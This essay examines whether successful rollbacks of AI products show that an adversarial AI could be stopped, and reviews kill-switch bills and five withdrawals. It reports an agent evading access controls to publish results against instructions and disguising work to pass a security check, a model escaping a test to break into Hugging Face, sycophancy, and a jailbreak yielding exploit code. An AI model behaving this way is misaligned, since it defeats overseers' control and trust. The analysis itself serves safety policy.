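# What rollbacks of AI products show about stopping an adversarial AI system

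## The claim that withdrawn AI products prove shutdown works

Companies that offer artificial intelligence (AI) models to the public sometimes take one back. Any act by which a developer stops offering a deployed model, for a time or for good, is a withdrawal. If the developer puts an earlier version in its place, the withdrawal is a rollback. Some people draw a reassuring conclusion from these events about AI systems that might one day do serious harm. Set out in steps, their reasoning runs:

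1. Developers have withdrawn deployed AI models many times.
2. Each withdrawal worked: the model stopped answering users, usually within days.
3. So developers could stop a dangerous model too.

Critics can accept that past withdrawals succeeded and still reject the claim that they prove shutdown works. They argue that the withdrawn models did nothing to stay in service and ran on computers that the developer or a business partner controlled. The faults behind the withdrawals had mostly caused embarrassment, so a delay of a few days did little harm. These cases did not test shutdown on a model that resisted it, had copies running elsewhere or did damage every hour.

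The critics argue only that an easy rollback under one set of conditions is weak evidence about a shutdown under different conditions. This doesn't prove that a shutdown would fail. High stakes might even help, since a company facing a disaster would presumably move faster than one facing bad press.

The numbered argument is a reconstruction. Many people say that AI can simply be turned off, but no well-known text appears to base that claim on product withdrawals. Barack Obama, then US president, gave the popular version in a 2016 interview with *Wired*, joking that one just needs "somebody close to the power cord". Charlotte Wilson, head of enterprise at the security company Check Point, makes a more direct link to rollbacks in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. She said that if AI attacked a country's infrastructure, people would want to "roll it back and switch it off". But she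 doubted that anyone could, because AI runs on phones, laptops and company networks as well as in data centres, and somebody would have to find all of it first.

Legislators who want a compulsory off switch hold a position somewhere between Obama's and Wilson's. In a press release from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, spoke of making sure that "humans keep the capability to control the technology we build". The word "keep" implies that humans have that capability now. Yet the sponsors' main complaint in the same release is that no rule requires developers to maintain a working means of intervention. On that view, the ability to stop a model depends on company practice, and past withdrawals are evidence only of that practice.

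### Passive and adversarial systems

Much of the disagreement is about what the system does while people try to stop it. A passive system takes no action that affects whether it keeps running. A chatbot that only returns text to whoever wrote to it is passive, even if the text is offensive. An adversarial system acts to lower its chance of being stopped.

The definition covers only what a system does. Some computer viruses disable antivirus software, though nobody thinks a virus is conscious or resentful. An AI model might likewise interfere with a shutdown because its training rewarded finishing tasks, because an attacker instructed it to, or for a reason nobody has identified. Engineers trying to stop it would face much the same practical problem in each case.

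Whether a system is passive also depends on how people deploy it. The same trained model may be passive behind a chat window and adversarial once a company connects it to tools. An agent is a model that has tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Agents matter to the argument because they can affect their own operation in ways a plain chatbot can't. An agent can be hard to stop without being adversarial, for instance if it has started dozens of programs for its task.

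A withdrawal is cooperative when the system does nothing to hinder its own removal. The critics object that a long list of cooperative withdrawals includes no case in which a system tried to prevent its removal.

### What a developer switches off

Most of these withdrawals concern hosted models, which run on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls. Users only send requests over the internet, each containing a message and the name of the model. A routing program checks the user's account and passes the message to one of many running copies of the model. Each copy is a program that has loaded the model's weights into the memory of specialised chips. It computes an answer, a process called inference, and sends it back. The weights are also stored as files, from which operators can start more copies.

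Operators can begin withdrawing the model by changing the routing, so that requests return an error or go to another version. Users can then no longer reach the model, although every copy of it may still be loaded and ready. In a rollback, this change is most of the work, provided that the operators have kept the earlier version in working order. They then end the running copies, which clears the weights from the chips' memory and frees the chips for other work. The stored files can stay where they are, and a developer may well want them to investigate the fault or bring back a repaired model.

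All of this depends on the developer controlling the machines that run the model. If a cloud company also serves the model, its staff have to make the same changes, or the model stays available through that company. If the developer has published the weights for download, it can close its own service but cannot shut down the copies on other people's computers.

Deleting a model takes much more work than withdrawing it. The developer would have to erase every stored copy, including backups and any copies that partners hold. If it missed one set of files, someone with suitable hardware could start the model again. If the model had copied itself to computers outside the developer's control, which researchers call self-exfiltration, closing the original service would leave that copy intact, and it too could be used to restart the model.

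Agents raise a further difficulty because much of their work happens outside the model. Typically, a separate control program sends the model the task and a log of the steps so far, and the model returns the next action. The control program carries out that action with a tool, such as by running a command, sending an email or placing an order, then adds the result to the log and sends it back to the model. Cutting off the model prevents it from returning another action, but does not end a program the agent has already launched on another machine, cancel a job it scheduled for midnight or recall an email it sent. The control program may also switch to another company's model when the first stops responding. To stop the agent's running tasks, operators therefore have to end the control program, trace and end whatever it started, and cancel its passwords and access keys. They can do all of this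 for one agent while the model continues to serve everyone else.

ITPro reports on a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, published in July 2026. It found that 79% of their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks' researchers had forecast 60%. The figure is probably more representative of businesses that use AI than of the few companies that build the leading models. But many agents run in those businesses, and a developer's record of closing its own services does not show whether a customer can find and stop the agents on its network.

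### Proposals for a compulsory kill switch

A kill switch is a prepared means of halting an AI system in an emergency, together with the authority to use it. The popular term does not specify whether the switch acts on the routing, the running copies or an agent's tasks. In September 2026, Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, said that a kill switch "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", as quoted in The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and "kill-switch" framework*. By then, members of Congress had proposed their own definitions.

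Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, on 23 July. They cited two recent events: an OpenAI model had escaped a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and the Commerce Department had resorted to an export law to shut down two models made by Anthropic. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

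- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use;
- shut the model down.

When writing its rules, the department would have to consider a graduated scale of responses that starts with slowing the model. One listed response is to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version, which would make rollback a tool of federal emergency policy.

The secretary of homeland security could order such measures after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and the technical records of its operation, so a shutdown under this bill would stop the service without destroying the model. The company would also have to notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied, which the department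 would verify by audit, inspection or other forensic review. An appeal would not suspend the order, and a company that violated the emergency provisions would risk a fine of up to $20 million a day.

Lieu's definition of a covered incident includes "sabotage of, or interference with" a lawful instruction to shut down. This clause would not require proof of the model's intent, though another clause mentions concealment of an "intention". The definition also covers unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, and cases where a model gains unauthorised access to its own weights while pursuing an unintended goal. It excludes anything that happens in structured testing, so it is debatable how it would apply to the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test but reached a real company.

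The bill applies mainly to hosted models, the kind that developers already know how to withdraw. Its initial definitions cover only companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The model must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. Developers that only publish weights or keep a model for internal use appear not to be covered, though the department could widen the definitions. The bill also does not expressly require a company to test its switch before an emergency, because the audit comes after an order. The department could perhaps add such tests by rule.

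The official record of the U.S. Congress lists the bill as H.R. 9917. PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, showed that by 5 October the bill had at least eleven cosponsors from both parties and no roll-call votes. If Congress does not pass it before the current session closes on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The same deadline applies to a similarly named pair of bills. On 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act, according to ITPro, and on 24 September Tom Kean Jr, a Republican congressman, introduced a House bill with that title. Kean said he wanted humans to remain in control of complex AI systems. A further bipartisan proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act of 15 September, concerns agents more directly and would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, develop standards and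 guidelines for controlling them.

California has gone further in considering how to prove that shutdown works. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, instructed the state's Government Operations Agency to advise him by 16 November on whether several changes to the law were feasible and would probably work. One change would require a kill switch for frontier models, the most advanced ones, and have an independent verification organisation check on an ongoing basis that the switch works. These organisations are outside bodies with the expertise to assess AI systems for safety. Newsom had signed a law on certifying them earlier that month, but the agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria and application procedures, so there may be no certified verifiers for some time.

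The agency's recommendations appeared on 16 November. The official summary, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), proposes that developers adopt verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains that the state could use this power when a company refused to contain a system itself. An order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News, relaying a report by Anadolu Agency) adds that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed.

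Al Bayan's Arabic-language report *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* gives the details most directly relevant to adversarial systems. Developers would plan with cloud providers how to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent specialists would periodically test these procedures and check that advanced models could not resist shutdown or copy their components to other servers. A company that had smoothly withdrawn a dozen products would still have to pass these tests, because none of those withdrawals involved a model that resisted. The agency also conceded that models already deployed on independent servers are hard to disable, and testing on the developer's own machines would not change that.

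As of 2 December these were still recommendations, and California had no power to order such a shutdown. Newsom said on 1 December that he would issue a further order the following week to prepare state agencies for newly drafted bills, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). The new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then recess until 4 January, the day governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Chris Micheli, a legislative expert interviewed in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), thought a special session before then was unlikely. The decision will probably fall to Becerra, who has promised to work with legislators to write "real shutdown authority" into law.

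## What happened when deployed AI models were withdrawn

Outsiders can reconstruct five withdrawals in some detail: one each by Microsoft (2016), Meta (2022) and Anthropic (2026), and two by OpenAI (2025 and 2026). The earliest case fits the view, held by critics of the shutdown argument, that such models are passive, hosted and mostly a source of embarrassment, but the latest cases fit it poorly. Still, no public account of the five describes a system that tried to stay in service.

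### Tay and Galactica

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated the way young Americans wrote online. People could talk to it on Twitter and on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Within hours, Tay was praising Hitler and abusing feminists. Its replies on Twitter were public, so nobody needed special access to notice. Digital Trends reported that some users were exploiting a "repeat after me" function that made Tay post whatever they typed.

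Microsoft's staff first deleted Tay's offensive tweets as they appeared, then took the chatbot offline about 16 hours after launch. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by some users. He promised to bring Tay back only when the company was more confident that it could anticipate malicious use.

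Tay came back before that. Early on 30 March it was on Twitter again, swearing and repeatedly posting "You are too fast, please take a rest". Microsoft had kept the software in order to repair it, and said it had activated the bot by accident during testing. It then took Tay offline again. Keeping a withdrawn system off is a separate task from turning it off, and a developer can fail at it even when, as with Tay, the system does nothing to bring itself back.

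Meta's withdrawal of Galactica in November 2022 was narrower. Meta had trained the language model on scientific knowledge and let the public try it through an online demo. Again, people outside the company found the fault. The computer scientist Michael Black posted examples of authoritative-sounding articles with no research behind them, some attaching real scientists' names to papers that did not exist. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* also reported that queries such as "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, probably because of automated filters.

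Meta took the demo down early on Thursday 17 November, three days after the first announcement. Papers with Code, the research-sharing site that worked with Meta on the project, thanked people for their feedback and said it had "paused the demo for now". *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) noted that it gave no reason. According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also called the project "paused" and defended it as a demo rather than a finished product.

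Meta withdrew only the Galactica demo, although Galactica is often grouped with Tay as a model that its developer shut down. Papers with Code said the models remained available to researchers who wanted to reproduce the results. Twelve days later, Snoswell and Burgess (2022) wrote in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that the model's code was still available for anyone to use. Closing the demo did not affect copies that people had already obtained.

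### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were then using each week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to the update's training, which combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as an additional reward signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

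Before the release, a few of OpenAI's testers reported that the new version "felt" slightly off. These testers are experienced staff who talk to each new version to catch problems that automated tests might miss. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy as such, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have checked their impression. The automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, in which a small group tries the new version while others keep the old one. OpenAI went with these measurements over the testers and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

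The flattery may even have helped the update pass its review, because people often rate agreeable answers highly and a flattering model can do well in user tests. There is no sign that GPT-4o flattered people in order to stay in service. But a developer can't use its off switch until it knows that something is wrong, and the flattery probably produced part of the evidence that OpenAI relied on.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer adds to every conversation. This reduced the problem quickly without altering the model's weights. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they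 wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

Those 24 hours are a useful baseline because they show how long a careful replacement took when OpenAI ran the service, had the earlier version ready and faced no obstruction from the model. The company could presumably have cut users off faster if it had been willing to leave them without a replacement, but it kept GPT-4o in service throughout and did not retire the model until much later.

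OpenAI's first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous" and could cause distress. In a fuller account a few days later, OpenAI said the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It listed mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour among its safety concerns, but published no estimate of the harm. With so many users, even a rare bad effect could have reached a lot of people in four days, so it is hard to call the episode merely embarrassing.

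### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

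Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found the fault. They used a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards, to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon told Anthropic first, according to a Financial Times report carried in The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

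Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, then mentioned the finding to White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Fortune (2026) reported that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. The call took place on Thursday 11 June according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), but according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Jassy raised his concerns on the Friday.

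The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of the hours that followed. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, says that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or pull the model, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior official told Politico the administration had pleaded with the company for hours and turned to export controls only as a last resort. But a person close to Anthropic told the Financial Times that the company had received no detailed concerns before the order and then had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic also says that the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5.

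President Trump personally authorised the restriction and chose Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to coordinate it, according to Quartz (2026). Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported, from a copy Bloomberg had seen, that the letter required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The restriction applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not tell the company to switch anything off.

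Anthropic went further than the letter required and disabled both models for everyone, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the practical effect "a global kill switch" and wrote that Anthropic pulled the models within hours.

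Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Customers who had built Fable 5 into their own software or agents had to find and redirect every connection to it, at some cost to their business. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned them to check whether any supplier was still routing requests to the suspended models. US officials and company executives told the Financial Times that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models. They did not name the models, so it is unclear whether any government users still had access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

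#### The government's reasons

In his letter, Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions, but officials later gave several, with different emphases. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Semafor reported a further motive in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

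Jeffrey Kessler gave the most formal explanation in July. He runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. He told a House committee that the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that he also acknowledged that no other department had conducted a review, and said the law did not require one.

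Anthropic argued that the danger was minor. It reported that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had a stake in these results, since it was testing its own product during a dispute. But it also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

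Officials feared that people would use Fable 5 to attack computer systems. Nobody accused the model of attacking anything by itself, and Anthropic said it had heard of no concerning jailbreak that had led to harm. The government judged the stakes to be high, but nobody has disclosed any damage done by 12 June.

#### A disputed power

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers Lutnick relied on. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second allows the Commerce Department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

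Both powers concern exports, and it is unclear whether a developer exports a hosted model by answering a foreign user's requests. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on a Harvard Law Review blog, called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued to have the order set aside.

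Anthropic had already complied by then, although it disagreed with the decision. The government stopped the models within hours, without shutting down any servers itself, by sending a letter to a company that had a great deal to lose from disobeying. A letter like that would not stop a copy of a model running on machines whose owner was unknown or beyond the reach of US law.

#### Restoration

The models returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, for US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, while the public still had no access to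 Fable 5.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his public statement, which refers to "the controls in the June 12 letter", so the government's dates match Anthropic's. The company restored access on 1 July, about 18 days after the suspension, and then began restoring it on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Fable 5 now had an additional classifier, which by Anthropic's figures blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. More harmless coding requests are also blocked than before, and Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead.

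Anthropic withdrew the models within a few hours of receiving the letter, but the delay was longer if counted from when Amazon told it about the jailbreak, which was before the government stepped in. If Sacks is right, officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to act. Apparently, the technical work of switching off the models was a small part of the delay, and much of the rest was spent arguing over whether it was necessary.

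### OpenAI's pause of a long-running agent

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had to pause internal use of a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. A limited number of staff had been using the model under monitoring. Around May, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

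The new model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models tended to give up, and it sometimes found a way around the restriction. In one case it got past controls on outside access and published its results on a public website, despite instructions to report them only on an internal channel. In another it disguised part of its work to get past an automated security check. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed this behaviour, and staff discovered it by monitoring the model in use.

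After the pause, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole task and can halt the task until the user has reviewed what happened. The company then restored limited access several weeks before its July post and said it had since seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. OpenAI has not published the date of the pause or how quickly it took effect.

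The pause could not undo what the model had already done. OpenAI quickly closed the public posting, but other people had seen the method and later used it in their own work. This was harmless because the method was a better way to train a small language model, but harmful software would have been just as hard to retract.

### The withdrawals compared

The table marks systems that had tools as "agentic", though such a system may still do nothing to hinder its own shutdown.

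| System | Passive or agentic | Where it ran | Stakes | Who decided | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Passive; posted replies in public | Microsoft's service, through Twitter and other platforms | Offence and embarrassment | Microsoft | About 16 hours after launch |
| Galactica, 2022 | Passive | Meta's demo; others could obtain the model | False scientific text | Meta | Three days after announcement, demo only |
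| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Passive | OpenAI's service | Risks to mental health among very many users | OpenAI | About 24 hours, starting three days after full release |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Passive in chat, agentic in some products | Anthropic's service and cloud partners | National security, in the government's view | US government restricted access; Anthropic disabled the models for everyone | Hours after the order, three days after launch |
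| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Agentic; evaded some restrictions | OpenAI, internal use only | Unauthorised actions, including outside the company | OpenAI | Not disclosed |

"Hosted" is the most accurate part of the critics' description, since Galactica is the only real exception. "Low-stakes" is wrong for Fable 5 if one accepts the government's reasons, and doubtful for the GPT-4o update. "Passive" does not fully fit the 2026 cases either. Anthropic offered Fable 5 in Claude Code and Claude Cowork, where it carries out tasks with tools, and customers could connect it to their own agents. OpenAI's long-running model was even less passive, since it worked around limits that OpenAI had set.

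Nobody has reported that either system resisted its withdrawal. Anthropic's statements mention no act by Fable 5 or Mythos 5 against the suspension. The officials who imposed it would have had good reason to publicise one, but their complaints were about the company. For the long-running model, the only evidence is OpenAI's own account, which mentions no attempt to prevent or delay the pause. Of the five cases, this one came closest to resistance, because the model had got round some blocks on single actions, which are small-scale stops. Whether it would have done the same to a pause of the whole system is unknown, because OpenAI does not mention giving it any warning, and a system cannot react to a shutdown it has no information about.

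Whatever their statistical value, these cases show that developers had access to the systems they were running. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic could all change what their users received, even when they had hundreds of millions of users. Meta had the same access to its Galactica demo, but not to other people's copies of the model.

These cases also show that somebody had the authority to act. In four of them, the developer used its ordinary authority over its own product. In the fifth, the US government brought about a worldwide suspension by sending a letter. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time government intervention had suspended general access to a model, and it succeeded before any court had tested the legal theory behind it.

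Companies' willingness to act was less dependable. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day, and OpenAI reversed a GPT-4o update that its trial users had seemed to like. In August 2026 OpenAI also paused a major training run over cyber risks (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). Yet OpenAI had released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, and according to Sacks, Anthropic would have kept offering Fable 5 if the government had not intervened. Anthropic disputes how serious the fault was, but it publicly argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be "cause for recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

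## What a run of successful withdrawals can and cannot establish

In all five withdrawals, the developer stopped the service it meant to stop, although Microsoft once restarted Tay by accident. People who take this record as proof that shutdown works could add more cases, perhaps reaching 20 withdrawals without a failure. What such a record would prove is a standard question in statistics, because doctors and engineers often have to estimate the rate of a failure that nobody has yet seen.

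### The failure rate behind a perfect record

The biostatisticians Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, treat the problem for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. Their method carries over directly. If each withdrawal fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

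p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all of 20 withdrawals succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 14%. If the true rate were that high, 20 straight successes would still occur about one time in 20. For the five withdrawals that outsiders can reconstruct in detail, the bound is 45%, and lowering it below 1% would take 299 successes without a failure. Carter and Woolson similarly warn doctors that a treatment may still be harmful even if a small trial found no harm.

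The bound is the worst rate that fits the data reasonably well, not a best guess. For a best guess, statisticians often use an 18th-century formula. Someone who starts with no opinion about the chance of success and then sees n successes in n attempts should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes, this is 21/22, or about 95%.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, apply the formula to software development methods that have always worked so far, and conclude that a significant chance of failure remains. They also argue that an observer who knows only that a program has run for some time without failing should give it only a 50% chance of running that long again. Civil aircraft systems are supposed to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To be even 50% confident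 from testing alone that a program would run for a billion hours without failing, engineers would first have to watch it do so, which would take more than 100,000 years. The same arithmetic limits how much confidence product withdrawals can justify in an emergency shutdown that has to work the first time. A 5% chance of failure may be far too high, and withdrawals are too rare to demonstrate a much lower one.

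Even the 14% figure holds only if the 20 withdrawals were independent trials. If one company made ten of them with the same staff and routing software, those ten were largely repeats of a single test.

However, people already know something about this problem. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that analysts should use everything they know when choosing a starting belief, because deliberately cautious figures can lead to bad decisions later. Engineers routinely stop and restart ordinary server programs, so they can reasonably put the failure rate for a passive hosted model far below 14%. But that experience, like the rollbacks, comes from programs that did nothing to stay running.

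### Whether an adversarial system belongs to the same population

The bound applies only to future cases from the same population as the past ones. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish two possible errors in a forecast based on earlier products. The sample may be unrepresentative of its population, or the new product may not belong to that population. Collecting more cases reduces only the sampling error. A thousand successful withdrawals of chatbots would lower the bound for chatbots to 0.3% but would not show whether that figure applies to a system that acts to prevent its removal.

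Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They wrote that faster computers had made much longer tests possible, but that other doubts then became more important, such as whether the test equipment could be trusted. A developer that rehearsed shutdown every night on a cooperative model would probably face a similar problem. After thousands of successes, the remaining doubt would be whether the rehearsals resembled the emergency.

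Philosophers of science call this the problem of extrapolation, which is how to decide when a causal finding from one population applies to another that may differ from it. Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008) is a standard treatment. According to Trott's review, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Steel rejects applying a finding to a new population by default unless someone knows of a relevant difference. Under that policy, people who knew less about the two populations could extrapolate more freely, because they could name fewer differences. In the case of shutdown, everyone already knows of a relevant difference, which is that only adversarial systems resist.

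Such a difference may be what Steel calls a "disrupting factor". *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009) summarises this as something that blocks every path from a cause to its usual effect in some part of a population. Operators' commands usually cause a model to stop. Effective resistance would be a disrupting factor, and we can't learn from a sample of passive systems how often it would occur.

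Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes three levels at which populations can differ: the values of the relevant variables, the strength of their effects, and the structure of the mechanism. If a new model runs on more servers than the old one, the difference is in a value, and operators can allow for it. An adversarial system differs in structure because it adds a causal path in which the shutdown attempt changes the system's behaviour, which in turn affects whether the attempt succeeds. Khosrowi uses the phrase "extrapolation based on hope" for assuming without evidence that such differences don't matter.

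Critics who demand proof of similarity run into what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To show that past withdrawals are a good guide to stopping an adversarial system, one would apparently need to know already how stopping such a system goes, which would make the guide unnecessary. Steel proposes to avoid the circle by tracing the process in the well-studied case and comparing only the stages where the two cases are likely to differ.

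His main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould that causes cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Researchers could not ethically feed it to people to find out which animal humans resemble, so they compared how the three species process it. Mice were very good at detoxifying it at the second stage of metabolism, but rats and humans were not, so the rat was the better guide to its effects in people.

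The last physical step of a shutdown works the same way on passive and adversarial systems, because a chip without power computes nothing, whatever model it was running. Obama's remark about the power cord is right about that step. The two kinds of system are likely to differ in whether anyone notices the danger, whether the people responsible act, whether the system can interfere with their commands, and whether every copy runs on chips those people control.

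Khosrowi doubts that Steel's method works well for predicting the effects of an intervention nobody has yet tried in the target population, at least with the statistical data economists prefer. He suggests that economists also consider qualitative evidence. Stopping a capable adversarial system is largely untried, so the most useful evidence probably comes from studying single stages closely, for example in experiments that give a model a chance to interfere with its own shutdown.

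### Random faults and adaptive opponents

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) illustrates an older version of this problem from computer engineering with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation and checks that the numbers match. With a 32-bit checksum, only about one randomly scrambled message in four billion would pass. But someone who deliberately alters the message can calculate a new checksum for it, and the forgery will pass every time. Billions of successful checks against noise would not have revealed this weakness, because random errors are not designed to pass the check.

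Backups have the same limitation. *Reliability and Security*, a 2004 Shostack + Friends blog post, gives the security researcher Crispin Cowan's view that redundancy can deal with random faults, but flaws that attackers induce need other protections. A second off switch is valuable if each switch occasionally breaks by chance, since both will rarely break together. It adds much less if a system that has learned to disable the first can disable the second in the same way.

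*AI safety mindset* describes a programmer who invents a fast but weak encryption method. The output looks random to the programmer, who never seriously imagines a determined person trying to break it. A developer would make a similar mistake if it planned for an adversarial system by reviewing procedures that had worked on chatbots.

It may still be possible to stop an adversary. A sender can replace a message's checksum with a message authentication code, which is calculated using a secret key. An attacker without the key can't produce a valid code for an altered message. Likewise, a shutdown control that the system can't reach would not depend on the system's cooperation. But someone has to attack a control to find out whether it is really out of reach, and past withdrawals did not include such attacks.

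### Comparing two hypotheses

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, makes the critics' point more exact. Take two hypotheses:

- **Any:** developers can stop any system.
- **Passive only:** developers can stop passive systems but not adversarial ones.

We update the odds between the two hypotheses by multiplying the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. If both hypotheses predict a 98% chance of success each time a developer withdraws a passive model, the probability of 20 successes in a row is about 0.67 under either one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds don't change.

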